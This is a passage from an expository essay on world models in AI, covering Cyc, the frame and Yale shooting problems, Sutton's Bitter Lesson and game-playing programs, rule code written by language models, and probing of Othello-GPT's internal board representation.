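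Cyc was inexpensive, at about $7 an assertion. Its forty years of work cost a fifth of what LeCun's start-up reportedly raised in its first round. Expense is therefore a weak argument against the idea behind Cyc, which would have been well worth the money if it had worked.

Cyc did find users. The search engine Lycos used it until 2001 to sort out ambiguous search terms. Other projects applied it to weaknesses in computer networks, a database on terrorism, questions from heart-surgery researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, and a program in which children learn mathematics by correcting a slightly confused virtual classmate. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready at last. Commercial work largely supported the company, Cycorp, from about 2007. This income is decent evidence that Cyc was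 useful, but it doesn't show how much of the use came from the general store of common sense and how much from rules that Cycorp wrote for each customer.

Critics judge the project by its original aim. In a 2015 book, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a catastrophic failure because it needed endless hand-fed knowledge and never began to grow on its own. Liu, in *Cyc*, calls it the greatest monument to logical AI but sees no evidence that it produced general intelligence, and says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Cycorp did give outsiders some access, releasing a free version, OpenCyc, in 2002 and a fuller one for researchers in 2006. But OpenCyc consisted mainly of facts about which things belong to which categories, and Cycorp withdrew it around 2017 because people kept mistaking it for the full Cyc system.

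The retrospectives written after Lenat's death in 2023 are kinder but don't dispute the result. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic, though Wolfram never managed to use the system. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, doesn't expect anyone to replace a language model with Cyc, but argues that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, as Lenat tried to do. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* quotes Marcus's judgment that Lenat never completely succeeded but showed part of the way.

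Lenat argued that a "veneer of intelligence" is sometimes not enough, and that anything deeper requires the knowledge people take for granted. He may well be right. He wanted this knowledge encoded by hand because he thought nobody would bother to write it down elsewhere. That reason now looks weaker, since by 2022 language models trained on ordinary text could answer that clothes left at the dry cleaner's are still there. Text evidently conveys a good deal of common sense indirectly. Marcus and his critics have been arguing about whether that knowledge is as reliable in a language model as an axiom is in Cyc.

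### The frame problem

Most of the assertions above describe how things are, but a world model also has to cover what happens when something changes. This was hard to do in logic long before Cyc. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a phone number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add a premise that nobody would think of stating, that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

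The premise is necessary because every conclusion has to follow from the axioms. An axiom might give the effect of looking up a number, which is that the person then has the number. It doesn't follow from that axiom that the person still has the telephone. For each action and each fact that the action doesn't affect, someone has to add a statement that the fact remains true. McCarthy and Hayes called the need for these statements the frame problem.

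A model with 20 actions and 50 changeable facts can need up to 1,000 statements (20 × 50), one for each pair of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 40 of these statements describe changes and the other 960 describe facts that an action leaves unchanged. Each new fact can add another 20 statements.

The fifteen-entry table for the line of five positions has no frame problem, since each entry gives the complete next state. That works because the state is a single number. Fifty facts that can each be true or false allow 2⁵⁰ states, more than a million billion, and a table would need an entry for every action in each state. People avoid such tables by describing large worlds fact by fact, but then they have to account for what each action leaves unchanged.

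The frame problem hardly affects ordinary programs. A database update changes the specified entry and keeps the rest. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, worked the same way. It listed the facts that each action adds and deletes, and left all other facts unchanged. But logicians wanted the rule "everything else stays the same" to be part of the model, so that a program could use it in proofs and combine it with other knowledge.

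The rule is hard to state in classical logic because it has exceptions, and adding an axiom never cancels an earlier conclusion. So in the late 1970s and 1980s McCarthy and others developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a conclusion can hold by default and be withdrawn when more information arrives. The default was that a fact persists through an action unless something is abnormal, and this one line seemed able to replace the 960. A conclusion then had to hold only in the versions of events with as few abnormalities as possible.

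### The Yale shooting problem

In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale showed that this doesn't work, using an example with three actions. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man whom later writers call Fred. The model tracks whether the gun is loaded and whether Fred is alive. Loading the gun makes it loaded, and firing it while it is loaded kills Fred. Otherwise, both facts persist by default.

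Anyone can see that Fred dies. The axioms, however, fit two versions of events:

| | Expected version | Unexpected version |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun loaded, Fred alive |
| After waiting | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After firing | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Fact that fails to persist | Fred's being alive, during the firing | the gun's being loaded, during the wait |

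In the expected version, the default fails once, when Fred dies. In the unexpected version, it also fails once, when the gun inexplicably becomes unloaded during the wait. Firing the empty gun then does nothing, so Fred stays alive, in keeping with the default. Removing either version's abnormality would introduce the other's, so both count as minimal. The logic therefore supports only the conclusion that either Fred died or the gun came unloaded. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in three of the leading nonmonotonic logics.

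The logic goes wrong because it treats the two exceptions alike. Firing a loaded gun gives a reason for Fred to die, but nothing in the story gives a reason for the gun to become unloaded. One early repair was to go through events in order and delay each abnormality as long as possible, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. Henry Kautz gave a counterexample in which you park your car in the morning and find it gone in the evening. Delaying every change implies that the car was stolen just before you looked, though it could have been stolen at any time that day.

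Raymond Reiter's solution, published in 1991 and based partly on earlier work by Edwin Pednault and others, uses no defaults at all. For each changeable fact, the modeller writes a single successor-state axiom that lists everything that can make the fact true and everything that can make it false. Let do(a, s) be the situation that results from action a in situation s. For Fred and the gun, the axioms could be:

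Loaded(do(a, s)) ⟺ a = load, or (Loaded(s) and a ≠ shoot)

Alive(do(a, s)) ⟺ Alive(s), and not (a = shoot and Loaded(s))

The first axiom means that the gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it, or when it was already loaded and the action wasn't firing it. In the story, the gun is loaded after "load" and stays loaded during the wait, because waiting isn't firing. Firing the loaded gun then makes Alive false, by the second axiom. The story has no second version, because the double arrow in each axiom rules out any change that the axiom doesn't list. Reiter's method needs about one axiom per fact, plus one per action to give the conditions under which the action is possible. For 20 actions and 50 facts, this makes about 70 axioms instead of up to 1,000.

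Reiter's title describes the method as a simple solution "sometimes". In its basic form, it covers actions with definite effects that the modeller has listed in full. Indirect effects need extra care, since moving a tray also moves the cups on it. More importantly for reliability, the proof that Fred dies depends on the list being complete. If a friend of Fred's secretly removes the bullets during the wait, the proof is still valid but its conclusion is false.

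The qualification problem, which McCarthy raised in the 1970s, is that a list of exceptions to a rule can always be extended. A car starts when you turn the key, unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. The people writing the rules have to stop adding exceptions somewhere, and the model is then right only when none of the missing exceptions occurs.

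### Deciding what is relevant

Reiter's axioms determine what follows from a model once somebody has chosen its facts and actions. Several philosophers took the frame problem to be about how to choose those facts and actions, or about how a mind with millions of beliefs finds the few that are relevant.

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known illustration of the frame problem in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot needs to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, adding thousands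 of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

Successor-state axioms would save the second robot from having to prove that its action leaves the walls unchanged, but they wouldn't help it think of the bomb.

Jerry Fodor argued that the search has no general limit, since almost any belief can bear on almost any other. He also showed that the assumption that most facts stay the same depends on which facts are chosen before reasoning begins. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" if his refrigerator is switched on, so switching it on changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The assumption is safe only because people don't describe the world in terms of fridgeons, and the model has no axiom that justifies leaving them out.

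Hubert Dreyfus had made a more sweeping argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). If a program needs a rule to decide which facts are relevant, it needs another rule to decide when that rule applies, and so on. He thought people escape this regress because they are already involved in a situation through their bodies and skills, so its relevant features stand out to them. The argument that no rule book can be complete is hard to rebut, but it is much weaker as a case that computers can't pick out what matters. A program can end the regress with a procedure that runs without needing another rule, as a search engine does when it ranks pages, and the procedure can be good without being perfect. Cyc did something similar. It had dozens of specialised modules, each of which took over a problem when it could make progress on it, and microtheories that narrowed the field. Dreyfus's argument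 does threaten any guarantee, because nobody can prove that such a procedure never overlooks something important.

### Where the brittleness came from

Being explicit doesn't alone make a model brittle. The table for the line and the axioms for the gun are fully explicit, and they are correct as long as only the listed actions occur. Some of the problems with expert systems came from what their builders left implicit. MYCIN's rules didn't record which links were causal, and XCON's rules didn't show the order in which they would run.

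Explicitness affects how a system fails. When doctors typed the name of a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response", so they knew immediately that it couldn't help. MYCIN did have an entry for the cholera bacterium, but nothing about effects of the disease such as dehydration, and it gave confident bad advice. A fixed vocabulary lets a system flag unknown words, but not unfamiliar situations described in words it already has. A network trained only on records of organisms and antibiotics would probably have made the same mistake with cholera, because its data wouldn't have included dehydration either. MYCIN's advantage was that McCarthy could read its list of entities and see what was missing.

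The need to write rules by hand explains XCON's difficulties better than MYCIN's. DEC's catalogue was finite and known to the company, but people had to change thousands of rules a year to keep up with it. Cyc also grew only as fast as people could write assertions, roughly 15,000 per person-year. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued in an influential essay that methods that build in human knowledge eventually lose to methods that exploit growing computing power, and Cyc fits that pattern. But writing axioms faster would have helped Cyc only if a finite number of them could be enough.

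The most likely root of the problem is that common sense is open-ended. This explains the cholera case, the potato in the exhaust pipe, and why Cyc grew to many times its estimated size without nearing completion. But Cyc was also hand-written, so its failure can't show how much each factor contributed. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 environments are explicit and machine-written, and they worked, but in small artificial worlds with a limited number of rules. Separating the two explanations would require a machine-written explicit model of everyday life on Cyc's scale. If that model still recommended only tetracycline for cholera, hand-writing wouldn't be the cause.

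## Game-playing programs: rules written by hand, learned, or generated as code

Board games test hand-written knowledge more clearly than Cyc did because they aren't open-ended. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and nobody disputes them, so the history of chess programs shows which hand-written parts learning has replaced and which it hasn't. That history is also part of the evidence for the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI.

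### What Sutton claimed

Richard Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective by a large margin. In his account, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their knowledge of the subject into their programs, which improved for a while and then levelled off. The breakthroughs eventually came from scaling up search or learning instead.

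Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, which leaves adding knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better. Sutton also thinks that built-in knowledge complicates programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He grants that adding knowledge and using more computation needn't conflict, but says that in practice they do.

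He therefore advises building in only the methods that discover things and leaving out what people have already discovered, such as simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents. Marcus disagrees and wants people to supply almost the same things, namely frameworks for time, space and causality.

### How search uses a model

To choose a move, a chess program starts from the current position. Its model of the game gives the legal moves and the position each one leads to. The program applies the model again to each new position, looking several moves ahead. It usually can't reach the end of the game, so it stops early and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, which estimates who is winning. Then it works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

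Suppose a program playing White can choose move A or B. Black has two replies to A, which score +1 and −3 for White, and two replies to B, which score +0.5 and 0. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −3 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B. If every score is wrong by up to half a point, the program still plays B. But if the program's model of the game omits Black's stronger reply to A, then A seems to be worth +1 and the program plays it. Searching deeper may not fix this mistake, because the reply is still missing from the game being searched.

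### From Deep Blue to MuZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined more than 100 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips. Sutton treats the match as a victory for massive search over human understanding of chess, and says that learning played little part in it. But Deep Blue also used a lot of human knowledge. Its engineers chose the roughly 8,000 features in its evaluation function, which covered things such as king safety, and set most of their weights by hand. So the match is good evidence that search works, but it does much less to show that hand-written knowledge doesn't.

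AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is better evidence for Sutton. It replaced the hand-written evaluation with a neural network that estimates the likely result of a position and gives each move a probability. The network started with random weights and learned from millions of games against itself. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising line of moves, evaluates a new position at the end, and updates the average score of every move in the line. Training adjusted the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

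DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules of chess. Its search used them to generate each position it considered and to recognise when a game was over.

MuZero, from 2019, searched without them. It has three learned functions. The function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, s⁰, which is a list of numbers. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, a, and predicts the immediate reward, r, and the next hidden state. The function f gives move probabilities, p, and a value, v, for any hidden state:

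s⁰ = h(observations)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs the actual moves through g for five steps. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities better match the real rewards, the real outcomes and the moves the search favored. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and did slightly better at Go. It also learned to play Atari games, for which it had no rules to use in its search.

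MuZero's model is a learned simulator that, as the survey *World Models* notes, predicts only the quantities that matter for planning. Its hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Two different positions can share a hidden state if every sequence of moves from them has the same rewards, values and best moves. The training therefore rewards coherence only where a difference affects the score. It doesn't require soundness either. MuZero ruled out illegal moves in the current position, but deeper in the search it could consider illegal moves and even continue past checkmate. It had to learn that such lines were worthless or never occurred.

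MuZero still depended on hand-written rules during training. It learned from millions of board games in which an ordinary program with the exact rules rejected illegal moves and determined the winner.

Stockfish has since dropped its hand-written evaluation too. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network, first trained on the older Stockfish's scores, and in 2024 they removed the hand-written evaluation completely. They kept the exact move generator and the search, which uses many human rules of thumb about which lines to skip. They refine these rules by playing huge numbers of test games.

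| Program | Rules used in the search | Evaluation of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | exact, hand-written | hand-written |
| AlphaZero (2017) | exact, hand-written | learned |
| MuZero (2019) | learned | learned |
| Stockfish (since 2024) | exact, hand-written | learned |

So learning replaced people's judgment of what makes a position good, as we would expect from Sutton's history. Most of these programs kept the hand-written rules, even though MuZero shows that a program can learn a substitute. This is probably because the rules are short and complete and take little compute to run, so a learned version can at best equal them. But nobody can state exactly what makes a chess position good, so the hand-written evaluation was always an approximation, and a learned approximation could beat it.

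Sutton could fairly reply that the rules define the problem rather than how to solve it. But they are also the program's world model, and outside games, programmers don't start with a complete one.

### Rules written by a language model

A language model can write the rules as code instead. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on ten games, including four they invented so that no language model could have seen them in training. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and records of five matches. It then wrote a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and so on.

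The researchers turned each recorded move into tests of the program. If a test failed, the error message went back to Gemini, which revised the code. This continued until every test passed or Gemini had used its 500 calls. A standard tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

In five of the games both players can see everything. The results, over 100 games going first and 100 going second, were:

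| Game | Accuracy of generated rules on new transitions | Games won against Gemini | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 of 200 (the rest drawn) | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200 of 200 | 3 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 100% | 182 of 200 | 0 |
| Chess variant | 100% | 200 of 200 | 189 |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200 of 200 | 200 |

A player that failed to produce a legal move forfeited the game, and the software didn't give players a list of legal moves. The backgammon and chess results therefore mainly show that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't keep to the rules. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence that the searching program played well. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so these margins are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

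The fairest test of the generated rules is a match against the same search using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won in any of these five games. Their detailed results contradict this for backgammon, where the program with generated rules lost 92% of the time when it went first and 93% when it went second. They don't explain these losses. A few wrong transitions in ten thousand could conceivably cause them if they affect important moves, but the fault could also lie elsewhere in the program.

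Games with hidden cards were harder because the program also has to infer which hidden states fit its observations. In gin rummy, the worst case, the generated rules were right on only 75–79% of new transitions after all 500 calls. The study's main result, that the program beats or matches Gemini in nine games out of ten, counts gin rummy as a win because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of their games. Against a player that moved at random, the program lost slightly on average, and against the search with the true rules, it forfeited 94% of games.

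Generated rules are useful for planning when they are correct. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that used generated code in a small simulated task scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules, while random actions scored 3.8. When the planner instead used a language model to predict each next state, it scored 0. Replies that the software couldn't read may have lowered that score, and this planner looked two steps ahead rather than three. Still, planning with a bad model can easily be worse than not planning, because the search selects moves that look good only because of the model's errors.

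Vaguer descriptions produce less faithful models. Of the 134 generated game models that passed the validity checks in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), only 28 matched the reference structure exactly. The language models mostly added structure and seldom omitted it. An addition isn't always a mistake, but it can create or remove strategies, so the planner may solve a different problem.

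### When the tests miss a rule

Researchers usually accept a generated model if it passes tests on recorded play. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a system for games with hidden information, also selects its programs by testing them on held-out replays. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Javier Aguilar Martín (2026) showed how such tests can mislead. He took the 5×5 chess variant from the DeepMind study and added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. He then left this rule out of the description he gave to GPT-5.4-mini.

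The extra rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of those between competent ones, who often avoid losing a general early. The tests came from about 40 random games. If a rule shows up in a fraction r of games, the chance that N games never show it is:

(1 − r)ᴺ

For r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is 36%. Doubling the number of games reduces it to 13%.

Nine of the twenty programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote passed every test, and none of their test games had ended under the extra rule. These programs scored 34.5% against an opponent that searched with the true rules, where an even match would give about 50%. Programs of this kind were right about at least 98% of the states that their own searches visited, but their errors were concentrated where close games are decided.

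Adding examples of the missing rule exposed the error, but even with 54 genuine examples, neither GPT-5.4-mini nor the larger GPT-5.4 worked out the rule. When the description included the rule, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly on the first attempt, and the program scored 53%. The failure to learn from examples may be a limit of those models, since GPT-6 Astra has worked out unstated rules in ARC-AGI-3, but no model can learn a rule from games in which it never appears.

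Chess programmers face the same difficulty with rules they write themselves. They check a move generator by counting the legal move sequences of each length from the starting position and comparing the totals with known values. There are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 119,060,324 of six. A generator that omits castling still gets these totals right, because White can't castle before the seventh move of the game, counting both players' moves. Programmers therefore repeat the count from other positions, chosen to allow castling and other rare moves.

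Programs for very small games can be tested exhaustively. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play, which amounts to a proof for that game.

### A strategy game with hidden rules

The games so far have short rulebooks. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight for hundreds of turns. Language models read reports from 475 simulated worlds and must forecast what will happen, infer hidden facts such as how often disasters strike, and predict the effects of a change, such as destroying a city. The software can rerun a world with and without the change, so each predicted effect can be checked against a measured one, though some randomness remains.

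On the overall score, 0 is the level of simple baselines and 100 is the estimated level of a predictor that knows everything except future random events. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the eleven models in the main comparison, at 29, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28. Sol scored 51 in the "expert" condition, where it also had calculation tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with regularities from 447 other worlds.

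In the main setting, the manual and tools raised Sol's accuracy on hidden rules from 50% to 70%, compared with 40% for always giving the most common answer. They also led Sol to largely ignore irrelevant edits, which otherwise changed its forecasts as much as real ones did. But its forecasts of events such as captured cities didn't improve. Explicit knowledge apparently helped most with questions about cause and effect, where Marcus expects networks to be weakest.

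The expert condition combined the manual with tools and extra reasoning, so their effects can't be separated. A separate test suggests that knowledge contributed to the improvement, because study notes alone improved a smaller model's predictions of effects (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next). Sutton's view also has some support. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 37 without the manual, closing more than a third of the gap between Sol with the manual and Sol without it. Astra was tested on a subset of 60 decision points, where Sol scored about the same as before.

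### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that learning moves human effort elsewhere rather than removing it. People still design the network, choose the training method, and collect and label the data. One of his examples is the prior knowledge built into convolutional networks. Sutton mentions in his essay that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances, so the two differ mainly over how much to build in.

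Brooks also described a failure caused by leaving out something important. A network trained for driving classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, but a camera's pixel colours vary with the light, and nobody had built in a way to correct for that.

His economic argument has held up less well. He thought that the rising cost of training and the slowing improvement of chips made Sutton's approach unsustainable. Companies have since spent far more on computation, and language models have improved greatly as a result. His complaint that Sutton counts only some of the human work still stands, since people had to program the games MuZero trained on.

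Marcus makes a simpler objection in *Game over for pure LLMs*, where he calls Sutton's thesis overstated. He takes the thesis to be that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering. Sutton's claim was a little weaker, since he accepted that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. But the chess programs support a version of the objection, because Stockfish improved through a combination of learning and hand engineering.

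Sutton doesn't read *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for ever larger language models, though many people do. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate what people say, not to predict what will happen. He thinks they lack real goals and depend heavily on human knowledge from text, so systems that learn from their own experience may overtake them. Marcus, in *The last few months have been devastating*, counts this as agreement with his critique. The two agree about the weakness of language models, but Sutton still proposes more learning as the remedy and hasn't endorsed hand-written frameworks.

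### Does the lesson apply to reliability?

Sutton's evidence is about performance, such as which program won the match or recognised more words. A program can lead on those measures and still fail badly in rare situations. KataGo, a Go program that combines the exact rules with a learned evaluation, plays far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained an opponent to exploit it that won more than 97% of their games. The opponent created positions in which KataGo misjudged the safety of large ring-shaped groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

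KataGo's transition rule was perfect throughout, but that didn't prevent a bad evaluation. It did ensure that KataGo never played an illegal move, however strange the position. MuZero had the same guarantee because hand-written code removed illegal moves from its final choice. The guarantee covers only the legality of moves, but it holds even in situations that never came up in training or testing.

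Sutton's lesson may well apply to who writes the rules. A language model trained on huge amounts of text can now write a correct program for a simple game in minutes, and people can read and test the result. This uses computation to write an explicit model, which fits both Sutton's history and Marcus's wish for models that people can inspect. But Aguilar Martín could certify the tic-tac-toe program only because he had the true rules to compare it with, and no such reference exists for most of what people want AI to do.

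## A network trained on Othello moves that represents the board

Aguilar Martín could certify a generated tic-tac-toe program because he could compare it with the true rules. Researchers can make a similar comparison with a network trained on a game without being given the rules, as long as they know the rules themselves. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained only on lists of moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). It is the only emergent world model that Marcus accepted as a solid result in 2025.

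### Moves without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move passes. Four discs start in the centre, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

Othello-GPT is a small transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and a game is written as a sequence of moves such as "F5 D6 C5". Nothing in the training data indicates that F5 is next to F6, that there are two colours, or that discs flip. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between expert players.

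On new games, the top choice of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on expert games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the low error rate came from memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version on random games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences it had not seen in training.

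Legal moves alone don't show that a network tracks the board, as the 1,000-row version of Connect Four shows. Li and colleagues therefore examined the network's internals.

### Reading the board

At each layer, the network's activity after a move is a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from this list whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and slightly more complicated ones with a hidden layer. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

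| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is the right comparison because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Compared with probes on the untrained network, the linear probes recovered little more of the board, while the more complicated ones recovered nearly all of it.

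That left open the possibility, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the probe rather than the network computed the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely ruled this out by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe then read the squares with up to 99.6% accuracy.

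A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, c. If the network's activity contains m and t, a linear probe can therefore read m but not c, while a probe with a hidden layer can multiply m and t to get c. So Li and colleagues' better probe probably did compute part of the result itself, but only this last and easiest step. Finding legal moves also doesn't require the colours, because the rules are the same for both players.

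*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the probes with a baseline that uses a record of who played on each square and when, but ignores flips. This baseline gets 81% of squares right. Garg's linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, which is below the baseline.

The baseline also shows which part of the network's board representation is a "learned" world model in the sense Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later defined. A weighted sum of the moves can show whether a square is empty, because that depends only on whether anyone has played there. But who owns a disc depends on every flip since someone placed it, so the network has to compute ownership.

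### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed it and looked at the predicted moves. Each test had five steps:

1. They gave the network the start of a game, recorded its activity partway through the layers, and used the probe to read the board.
2. They chose one square to change, for example by turning a white disc on E6 black, and used the rules of Othello to work out which moves would be legal on the altered board.
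3. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activity in small steps towards a state in which the probe would read the altered board.
4. They put the adjusted activity back into the network and let it compute the next layer. That layer also draws on activity from earlier moves, which still fits the old board, and this partly undid the change. They therefore repeated the adjustment at each remaining layer.
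5. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the mismatches, meaning illegal moves included and legal moves left out.

In step 3, each adjustment to the activity x follows the formula

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. This is how engineers usually train a network, except that here the weights stay fixed and the activity changes.

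In 1,000 tests, the average number of mismatches was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when Li and colleagues did not change the network's activity. Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so mismatches come in pairs, and at most 6% of the tests contained an error. In another 1,000 tests, on altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the change.

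Editing the network's board representation changed its predictions to the moves that the rules allow on the new board. This shows that the later layers use the representation, which a probe alone could not have shown. If they did not use it, the predictions would have stayed the same, and if the edit had simply damaged the network, the predictions would have become worse in no particular direction. The unreachable boards are the most convincing evidence, because no training game could have shown the network which moves are legal there.

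Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit. They added one fixed vector to the network's activations at each layer, in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for the chosen square. Flipping a disc this way gave an average of 0.10 mismatches, and erasing one gave 0.02. A simpler edit is better evidence because it is less likely to supply information that the network lacked. The result doesn't necessarily hold for other games, as Balogh and Jelasity found with chess networks.

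### A bag of heuristics

A person would track the board by going through the moves in order and flipping the trapped discs after each one. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer can't do this, because it would need about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has to work out the effects of up to 60 moves in eight layers.

In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined individual units to see how it does so. Their best guess was a bag of heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give one of the rules they found, which belongs to a single unit near the start of the network:

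If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

"Theirs" here means belonging to the player who has just moved, since the network is predicting the other player's reply. The rule is right when the new disc on A4 and an older one on D4 trap two discs between them, because all four then belong to the same player. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, or on whether anything is on D4. When it is wrong, other units have to outweigh it. The rule also covers only these squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs other units.

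Lin and colleagues found a more orderly arrangement in the later layers, where the network computes the legal moves from the board. Many units there respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. An 8×8 board has 1,036 such patterns, and for about three quarters of them, a single unit matched the pattern almost perfectly.

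"Heuristic" is a misleading word for this second stage. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, so a complete set of exact detectors would implement the rule case by case, much as computer chips add numbers by running many small checks in parallel. Othello-GPT is still a bag of heuristics, because rules like the one for A4 are only usually right.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by trying to predict each unit's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the position. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in the sixth layer (layer 5 in their numbering). They then switched off the units that detected a particular pattern. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases, compared with 9% when a different pattern made the move legal. The units therefore do roughly what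 their descriptions imply, but a move usually keeps at least a tenth of its original probability without them. They conclude that they are missing other mechanisms, and cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move without following rules of this kind.

The network also seems to use shortcuts that don't require the complete board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board after move 30 changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 mismatches compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the board and the shortcuts apparently both contribute.

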